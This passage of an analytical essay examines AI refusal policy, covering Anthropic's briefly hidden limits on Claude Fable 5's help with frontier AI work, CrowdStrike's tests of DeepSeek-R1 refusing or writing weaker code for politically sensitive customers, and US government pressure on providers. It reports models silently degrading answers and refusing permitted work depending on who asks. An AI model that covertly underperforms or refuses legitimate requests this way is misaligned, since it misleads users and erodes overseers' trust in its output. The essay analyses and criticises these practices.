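- Steering vectors push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction while it works.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adjusts the model's behaviour by training a small number of parameters.

Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so they could have affected a large share of some customers' work. If the affected organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the limits would have weakened responses to up to 30% of their requests. AI developers probably sent more than that, so the true share was probably lower.

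Anthropic's stated worry was that Claude would help other developers build systems as dangerous as its own, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was unsure how severe this risk was. This was also a safety reason for enforcing a commercial rule, since Anthropic said its terms already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models. It added that technical limits would avoid helping the people most willing to break those terms.

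Objections began within hours, some from safety researchers who usually side with Anthropic. Goldman quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety "has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". If people come to see one safety rule as a pretext for protecting the provider's business, they will also trust the provider less when it refuses to write malware.

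Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that the model would become "a bit dumb" when researchers used AI to study Alzheimer's disease. According to Anthropic's description, the rule did not apply to most such work.

Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its explanation. Anthropic said that visible safeguards take time to develop because people can probe them, so they have to be robust. It said it could release a hidden safeguard sooner and target it more narrowly, with very few false positives. It now called the decision to use a hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would instead get the same visible fallback as blocked security requests, though Anthropic warned that false positives might rise.

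On 11 June Anthropic replaced the passage in the system card and recorded the change in a changelog. It also removed a footnote from a section on the risk that its models might undermine research at other AI developers, which concerns a model that has gone wrong and acts against its users. The hidden limits that Anthropic deliberately built in were a milder version of the same behaviour.

By then Anthropic had also given a national-security reason. A spokesperson told Fortune that the safeguards kept Claude from helping adversaries optimise their chips, because the US and its allies were ahead in chips and the software that runs them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, also notes that Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public earlier that month. A company preparing to go public has a strong interest in keeping its lead, but the filing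 doesn't show that this interest produced the rule.

### What later models kept

Anthropic ended the secrecy but kept the restriction. The October version of its article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks" among the requests that Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 may pass to an Opus model. The examples are distributed training, AI chip design and low-level code for "certain non-standard chips". Pretraining software is no longer among the examples, though the list isn't meant to be complete. The chip item fits the national-security reason well, but the article doesn't define "non-standard".

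Fable 5.2 probably has the same rule, though this is less clear. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology but doesn't mention AI development. That omission is weak evidence that the rule was dropped, because Anthropic's summary of Fable 5.1's safeguards also left out AI development, and the rule applied to that model. In late November, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* still listed a refusal category called "frontier_llm", though it didn't say which models use it.

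The developer guide describes this category in commercial terms, as requests that could help develop competing AI models, which Anthropic's contract restricts. It doesn't mention the danger of faster AI development. It warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the block.

A researcher whose harmless request triggers the classifier pays for the refusal even if Fable hasn't produced any output, while a security researcher blocked at the same point pays nothing. Anthropic says it charges for some categories to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it chose categories with few false positives. But a small number of false positives can still be a large share of the blocks. If the classifier flagged 0.03% of requests and half of those were harmless, it would make only 150 mistakes per million requests.

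Researchers blocked by mistake have few ways to get the block lifted. The October help article directs defenders to the Cyber Verification Program, and Anthropic has a similar programme for life sciences. The article offers only a feedback button for blocks on AI development. An academic group that trains models to study their safety can use the button to report a mistaken block, but the article names no programme through which the group could show Anthropic who it is and what precautions it takes.

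### Bans on building competing models

Anthropic told Fortune that a ban on building competing AI systems is standard across the industry, and its main rivals' terms support this. By 2025, OpenAI's terms of use forbade customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, and Google's terms for the Gemini API (its service for developers) forbade using the service to develop models that compete with it. Anthropic's consumer terms were broader, covering any competing product or service, with the training of AI models as one example.

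Anthropic's ban, read literally, would cover a developer who uses Claude Code to build a rival coding agent. The classifier targets a much smaller set of tasks, so Anthropic doesn't appear to use it to enforce the whole clause. Fable 5 was unusual because Anthropic built part of the clause into the model's safeguards, whereas companies normally enforce their terms by closing accounts or going to court.

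In "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions", the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue that the restrictions in AI companies' terms of use may be hard to enforce in court, partly because copyright doesn't protect most of what models produce. They expect bans on competition to be even harder to enforce than rules against harmful use. A classifier that blocks the request makes enforceability almost irrelevant, because the customer never gets the code.

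Competition law could limit such a rule, though mostly for very powerful companies. American courts generally let even a monopolist choose whom it deals with. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Verizon v. Trinko* in 2004, while leaving narrow exceptions. European law is stricter with dominant companies. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice considered Google's refusal to let a car-charging app run on Android Auto, its system for car screens. The court held that such a refusal can be unlawful if the company built its platform for outside developers, even if the refused app can survive without the platform.

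A rival that a coding agent refused to help could try the same argument, but it would first have to show that the provider dominates a market, which would be hard while developers can choose from several capable agents. The court also accepted that a company may refuse access to protect its platform's security. A provider would presumably offer a similar safety defence, and a regulator would have to decide whether the danger was real and whether a milder rule would have dealt with it.

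Another, simpler defence doesn't depend on safety. The essay *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help others build frontier models even if its motive is partly competitive, and that hiding the limits was the serious mistake. This argument is persuasive for a company with several strong rivals, since few people expect a carmaker to design engines for its competitors. A provider that relies on this defence should say that the rule protects its business, so that users can judge its safety rules separately.

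### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive customers

Government interests can also affect what a model will build. The most detailed test of this comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It ran the full model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app couldn't affect the results. Each test was a single request for code rather than a long session with a coding agent.

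The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas, such as databases and cryptography, and varied only the description of the customer. R1 might be told, for example, that it was writing code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They used 121 versions of this wording and ran every task five times with each version, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another language model scored how vulnerable each piece of code was, from 1 to 5. A person scored 85 of the answers as a check, and the automated judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

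R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompts contained no politically sensitive wording, and in 27.2% when the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet. It also openly refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, while the Western models in the study almost always complied.

R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so CrowdStrike could read what preceded these refusals. The reasoning sometimes identified Falun Gong as a sensitive group and then set out a detailed plan for the code, but R1 still refused the request. No outside filter was running, so CrowdStrike concluded that the refusals came from the model itself and called the behaviour an "intrinsic kill switch".

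In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a web app for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, using a longer prompt with several sensitive terms. One result looked finished, with a sign-up form and an administrator's panel, but it never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel and read the users' details. Every repeat of the test produced severe flaws, and 35% of the apps stored passwords insecurely. A similar request for a football fan club's website also produced flaws, but CrowdStrike judged them much less severe. The two prompts differed in more than one respect, so this comparison is less controlled than the main test.

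The refusals are stronger evidence than the Tibet figure. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked an especially bad result, because it gave no matching figures for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other customers in Tibet. Each version of the wording produced 250 answers, so the Tibet figure of 27.2% represents 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also came from 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. At that rate, 120 comparisons would produce three or four such gaps even if politics made no difference.

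CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code. This is better evidence than one extreme case, but the post doesn't include the underlying rates. The test also lacked a useful control, such as a customer in Bhutan. Tibet is politically sensitive in China, but it is also an unusual place to mention in a programming request. If R1 had written equally poor code for the Bhutanese customer, the cause might have been unfamiliar wording rather than politics. By contrast, a 45% refusal rate is far too high to be explained by chance variation in sampling.

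CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained the model to follow them. R1 could then have learned to associate certain groups with bad things, and behaved badly in other ways when they came up. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour makes it worse at unrelated tasks. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to know whether this happened.

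CrowdStrike also has something to gain from alarming results, because it sells security products and its post advertises them. Politicians quickly used the findings. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who had sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from US government devices, said they showed that the Chinese Communist Party would use any tool to undermine American security. Uren thought the technical results didn't fully justify that claim.

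An independent replication would help more than further argument about CrowdStrike's motives, and it should be possible because anyone can download R1. The post doesn't list the 50 tasks, so researchers would need to get them from CrowdStrike or write their own. They should also test DeepSeek's newer models, since results for a model from January 2025 may no longer apply.

### What changes when a refusal is hidden

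R1 refused some requests openly and answered others with less secure code. The refusals are much easier to detect. If a model refuses 45% of requests for a particular customer, someone who tries five times has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal. To detect a rise in vulnerable code from 19% to 27% with reasonable confidence, a tester would need about 400 answers with the sensitive wording and 400 without it, and would have to check each one for vulnerabilities.

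The hidden limits on Fable 5 would have been even harder to test. CrowdStrike could compare results on the same programming task with and without the word "Tibet". Anthropic's rule applied to the task itself, so a tester who removed distributed training from a request would have changed the task. The natural comparison was the same model without the limits, but Anthropic controlled that model.

A user who gets an open refusal loses some time, but can then reword the request or go to a competitor. A user who gets silently weakened code may build on it for weeks. If the code has security flaws, they can also harm people who never dealt with the provider. Suppose the small online shop were based in Tibet and its owner asked R1 for a login page. The owner would notice a refusal immediately, but might learn that passwords were badly stored only after someone had stolen them.

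Hidden limits also make other answers less trustworthy. Anthropic expected to weaken answers in only 0.03% of traffic, but any AI researcher who got a disappointing answer from Fable 5 had reason to wonder whether it had been weakened. Because researchers couldn't recognise false positives, they couldn't report them, and Anthropic would have had to find its mistakes without their help.

Anthropic's argument for hiding the limits was still partly persuasive. A narrow hidden safeguard might have harmed fewer researchers than the broader visible one that replaced it, and would have been harder for a rival lab to get around. However, the estimate of very few false positives came from Anthropic itself, and hiding the safeguard removed the best way to check it.

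Hiding a limit on a model's help is harder to justify in security work, where a weak answer can itself do harm. If the model deliberately fails to report a flaw, a defender may conclude that the program is safe, while an attacker loses only some time.

### How an outsider could test the motive

Nobody outside a company can observe its motives, and a company may have several at once. Outsiders can compare the reasons it gives with what its rule does, though. Three questions are useful:

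- Does the rule bind the provider too?
- Is it limited to the danger the provider describes?
- Would a body with no stake in the outcome adopt it?

Anthropic's rule on AI development doesn't apply to Anthropic itself, and Howard objects that this concentrates power. Fable 5's system card includes examples of staff using the unrestricted version in their own work, such as research on steering a model. The Fable 5.1 card reports how much the model speeds up Anthropic's research.

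This test can't settle the matter alone, because there is sometimes good reason for a safety rule to exempt the people who apply it. Anthropic needs staff who can attack its own safeguards, and it would be odd to call its ban on public ransomware self-serving for that reason. The exemption for AI research is different because it gives Anthropic an advantage in its main business. Anthropic could reply that its safeguards are better than other developers', but it would be judging its own safeguards.

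Anthropic does better on narrowness, because a company that only wanted to hold back competitors could have blocked much more, including rival coding agents and the small models that other businesses train for their own use. The classifier concentrates on the infrastructure for the most powerful models, where the stated danger lies. But Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 wasn't close to replacing its researchers, and that the company had seen no sustained doubling in its pace of progress due to AI. These findings make the danger look less urgent, though they don't contradict the rule, since the model could still speed up rivals by a smaller amount.

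A neutral body would probably not adopt the rule as it stands. If it shared Anthropic's fear, it would limit every frontier developer, or inspect each one's safeguards before letting it use the model. It probably wouldn't exempt one company just because that company vouched for itself. The national-security reason has a similar problem. An American official might adopt a rule against helping foreign chip designers, but an international body with Chinese members wouldn't.

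Made-up requests that an agent would refuse under some of the possible motives but not others are more informative than requests it would refuse under all of them. The last column of this table gives the likely result under Anthropic's published rule.

| Who asks, and for what | If the motive is safety | If it is competition | If it is national security | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A US rival with equally good safeguards wants faster training software | Allow | Block | Allow | Block |
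| A Chinese chip designer that makes no AI models wants help with an AI chip | Block | Allow | Block | Block |
| A US start-up wants to build a coding agent on an existing open-weight model | Allow | Block | Allow | Allow |

Competition alone predicts only the first result, while safety and national security each predict the other two. The rule therefore looks more like a crude safety or security measure than a purely commercial one. The first result is the best evidence of commercial interest, because Anthropic could avoid it by offering verified access to developers with good safeguards, as it already does for security firms and biologists. It may have practical reasons not to, since inspecting a rival's safeguards would be difficult and the rival might refuse.

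R1's treatment of Falun Gong is easier to judge. The programming tasks were the same for every customer, so the refusals depended on who wanted the code rather than what it could do. A login page is no more dangerous because Falun Gong uses it. CrowdStrike's list of customers also included the Islamic State, which the United Nations and many governments treat as a terrorist group. A neutral body might well refuse to build software for the Islamic State, but a body not answerable to the Chinese government would have no similar reason to refuse Falun Gong.

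These tests work less well for R1's insecure code, because DeepSeek may never have decided to produce it. If it was a side effect of training, the better test is whether DeepSeek checks for such differences and corrects them once someone points them out. Anthropic's safety reason depends on Fable giving other developers help they can't get elsewhere. If an open-weight model becomes equally good at building AI systems and Anthropic still blocks this work, competition will be a better explanation than it is now.

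## When governments direct or punish private refusals

A legislature is the obvious candidate for a rule-maker with no product to protect. It can bind every provider at once, courts can review what officials do under its laws, and voters can replace its members. In 2026 the US government intervened repeatedly in what AI companies allow, which provides some evidence of how public control works. In most of these interventions, officials used existing powers or made requests of the companies, without any new law.

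### How governments control speech through companies

The legal scholar Jack Balkin described this way of governing before coding agents existed. In "Old-School/New-School Speech Regulation" (2014), he contrasted older methods of controlling speech, such as fining or jailing the speaker, with newer ones aimed at the companies that carry it. A government may threaten those companies, ask for their help or offer them something in return. In "Free Speech Is a Triangle" (2018), Balkin placed governments, infrastructure companies and speakers at the three corners. Governments press the companies and the companies control the speakers, who may never learn that an official was involved.

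Balkin worries especially about collateral censorship, in which a company blocks other people's lawful speech to keep itself out of trouble. Much of what a classifier blocks, such as a live attack, isn't speech in the legal sense, but the provider has the same incentive. Suppose that wrongly blocking a request costs a provider $1 in goodwill and that allowing a harmful one costs it $1,000. The provider saves money by blocking any request with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. If officials can take the whole model off the market, allowing a harmful request might cost $10,000, and the threshold falls to about 1 in 10,000. The newly blocked requests are no more dangerous than before. Blocking them is an improvement if the provider had been ignoring harm to victims, but not if the extra $9,000 comes only from its fear of officials.

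American law gives users little protection when officials pressure a company to refuse their requests. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech for them. But in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), it held that social media users who sued federal officials over the removal of their posts lacked standing, because they hadn't shown a strong enough link between the officials' pressure and the platforms' decisions. A developer blocked by a classifier would probably find that link even harder to show.

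### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control order covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the US, because US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Tom's Hardware notes that the ban covered Anthropic's non-citizen staff.

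The order didn't bar Americans, but they lost access too. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The shutdown was less selective than a classifier, since even an American web designer who had never asked about security lost access to Fable 5.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objects that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic understood the jailbreak to consist mainly of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company argued that recalling models over such narrow findings would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. This is Anthropic's account, and officials may have known more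 than they put in the letter. Their general fear was reasonable, since British government testers also got Fable 5 to help with parts of an attack.

After negotiations, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile worked with officials on the new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique. CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

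The settlement led to false positives for programmers, although Anthropic had argued throughout that the blocked behaviour was routine defensive work. This is one of the clearest examples of collateral censorship. Anthropic designed the classifier, though, and nobody has published what officials asked for, so the company may have blocked more than it had to.

Anthropic also promised to give government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials about serious jailbreaks, show them its reports on attackers before publication, and set aside computing power for government research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

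*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, treats the order as an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. Such checks would let a company comply with the next order without cutting off Americans. But everyone, including a shop owner who only wants a login page, would have to prove their citizenship to use a coding agent.

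Officials also help decide who gets the fewest refusals. For Specialized Access, the top tier of its verified-access programme, Anthropic says every organisation is reviewed "in depth in collaboration with the US government". Existing Project Glasswing members keep the current models without a new review. The government can probably recognise a front company for a foreign spy agency better than Anthropic. But the programme's rules don't specify which agency takes part, what it looks for or whether it has a veto. A European grid operator that wanted to test its own control systems would have to satisfy a foreign company and perhaps a foreign government, and if it was rejected, it might not learn which of them had objected.

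### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In June the government punished Anthropic for blocking too little, whereas Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, began because the company refused to allow enough.

Anthropic had held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025. It had loosened its usual terms for national-security work but still prohibited using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree.

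Amodei refused the Pentagon's demand to remove Claude's safeguards. According to Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*, Hegseth had threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force the company to comply. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since the first treated Claude as a danger and the second treated it as essential. A Pentagon spokesman replied that the department didn't want weapons that operate without human involvement, but added, "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms". The dispute was therefore at least as much about who decides how the military may use Claude as about what the military would do with it.

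The Pentagon has a serious democratic argument that a company selling software to an army shouldn't write that army's rules, since Hegseth answers to an elected president and nobody elected Amodei. But Congress hadn't written those rules. The limits on autonomous weapons were the Pentagon's own policies, which it could change. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had legislated on weapons and surveillance.

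The department could also have bought from another supplier, as it already had agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Instead, on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic executives said the designation could cost the company billions of dollars in lost business and damaged reputation, according to CGTN (2026).

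Hegseth made the two designations under different statutes, so the litigation split into two cases. Anthropic (2026) explains in its brief to the appeals court in Washington that one designation rests on a federal procurement law and the other on a law specific to the military. On 26 March, a California judge provisionally blocked the military-law designation, finding that the Pentagon appeared to have retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The California court ruled against that designation again in August (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), describes the August decision as a finding of unconstitutional retaliation for speech.

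The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result on the procurement-law designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September. The two-judge majority, in an opinion by Judge Katsas, found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Henderson dissented.

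The government argued that Anthropic's influence over its own model is itself the danger. At the hearing in May, it said the company might "pull the plug" because of its "ideological" views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority accepted the argument about influence. That argument is fair as a description of the technology. A provider can retrain a model, tighten a classifier or close an account, and a unit that depends on a coding agent would have a real problem if the agent stopped during an operation.

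But the argument applies to every provider that keeps control of its model, including those the Pentagon still uses. Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract the department had signed, whereas supply-chain rules usually make people think of a hostile country hiding a flaw in a component. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, criticises the ruling for widening what counts as a risk and leaving contractors uncertain. The administration also weakened its case a little in May, when its lawyers were defending the designation while other officials worked out how to use Mythos against cyber threats.

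Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different designations. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear its case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it probably would, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

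Different departments acted in the two disputes with Anthropic, and for different reasons, so the disputes don't show that the government has a consistent view of refusals. In both, though, officials acted as if they could change the company's rules by threatening its business.

### The request to pause cryptography research

The latest dispute concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the government and withheld their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat and don't affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

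The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks other countries' codes and helps protect American ones, reportedly wanted a pause in AI-powered cryptography research as well as discretion. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused this work at the agency's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One source said Anthropic had been on hold since October. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause, and VandeHei wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that it was unclear whether all the companies had agreed to one.

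According to the same two sources, the NSA is considering rules that would go further:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The agency would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements, or who would enforce them. The last proposal would affect ordinary users of coding agents, and OpenAI and Anthropic say they are already doing something similar by tightening safeguards so that neither the models they sell nor the ones they keep in-house will help anyone devise new ways to break common cryptographic systems. The companies may well have wanted such safeguards anyway, but a student whose agent declines to look for flaws in an encryption algorithm can't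 tell whether the company or the NSA wanted the request blocked, and under *Murthy* that uncertainty makes the refusal hard to challenge in court.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supports careful disclosure and closer work with security agencies but objects to slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). People trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so finding a weakness is part of defending it. Goldwasser also argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, but the argument is standard among cryptographers. OpenAI and Anthropic cited the article in their joint statement, which is probably as close as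 they came to criticising the NSA in public.

The security expert Christopher Soghoian made the same point about other countries, telling Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Some estimates partly support him, putting Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that holds for cryptography, a Chinese laboratory could find in January what an American one found in October. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done sooner, and many organisations will take longer. A pause might therefore protect some systems but not most. It also stops the laboratories from finding other weaknesses.

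Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disagrees with critics of the government's role. He said on a podcast that encryption is a special case because the state's interest is so strong, and that officials were right to decide "who sees what when". This is a reasonable view of who should see a dangerous discovery, but a less persuasive argument for letting the NSA set the rules, because the agency has a stake in the outcome. If it sees a flaw first, it can have the flaw fixed or use it to spy, and outsiders may not learn which it chose.

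The proposed clearances would also sort researchers by nationality, much as the June order did. One source said that some non-American cryptographers could be barred from seeing their own work. A researcher affected by a private request to a company has no published rule to challenge, whereas in the 1990s Daniel Bernstein could challenge the licensing rule that kept him from releasing his encryption program.

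### Public rules compared with private pressure

Anthropic says it wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases. Its June statement asked for a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and after the suspension it called for rules that apply equally to all developers of the most capable models. Amodei returned to the subject in a public letter on 1 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) lists his proposals, including mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block training or releases.

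VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind leaders asked for strict limits on the same day. David Sacks, a White House adviser, dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, meaning established companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. The suspicion is fair, because large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. But a proper legal process would also have protected Anthropic from an order like the one in June, so the company has an obvious reason to want such a process even if it isn't trying to keep out competitors.

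The strongest argument for public rules is that they apply equally to every company. The June order applied to one company over flaws that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. A law that set a threshold for dangerous capability would have covered both models or neither. It would also have weakened providers' commercial incentive to be lax, because a customer refused by one company couldn't get the same prohibited help from its main competitor. But a mistaken rule would bind every domestic provider, leaving a wrongly refused user with only foreign or open-weight models.

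Courts have done less than the theory predicts. Of the government's interventions in 2026, the Pentagon's designations produced the fullest public reasoning, and Anthropic could contest them only because it had the money and a clear legal injury. It also had to wait 17 days after suing in California for even a provisional order, nearly as long as the whole suspension of Fable 5. A company losing sales every day will usually do better to negotiate, in which case no judge decides whether the officials were entitled to act.

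Elections are an even weaker check when voters don't know what officials are doing. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's scrutiny to "a secret regulatory regime". He still calls its handling of the cryptography findings smart and proactive, and that view has some merit, because a public hearing about a flaw in the internet's encryption could help attackers find it. But the government could keep the flaw secret and still publish the rules for pauses, including which agency may ask for one, on what grounds and for how long. Judges could review the classified evidence in private.

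Congress shows little sign of writing such a law. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described industry warnings running into "political intransigence", and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's latest proposals had been received coolly outside Anthropic. The best defence of what officials did in June is that they can't wait years for a statute when they think a model is dangerous. But because they got most of what they wanted without a statute, they have less reason to seek one afterwards.

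A law on refusals would not necessarily be good. China already has public rules on what AI services may produce, and those rules may be why DeepSeek's model refused to write code for Falun Gong. American legislators could also order providers to block more requests.

Even the process Anthropic describes is mainly a procedure for disputes between the state and the provider. It would have given Anthropic reasons and a hearing in June, but nothing to the programmers whose debugging sessions the new classifier interrupted. To cover those programmers, legislators would have to give users their own right to a reason and a review, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for some platforms. They could also require providers to disclose when they have blocked a category of work at a government's request.
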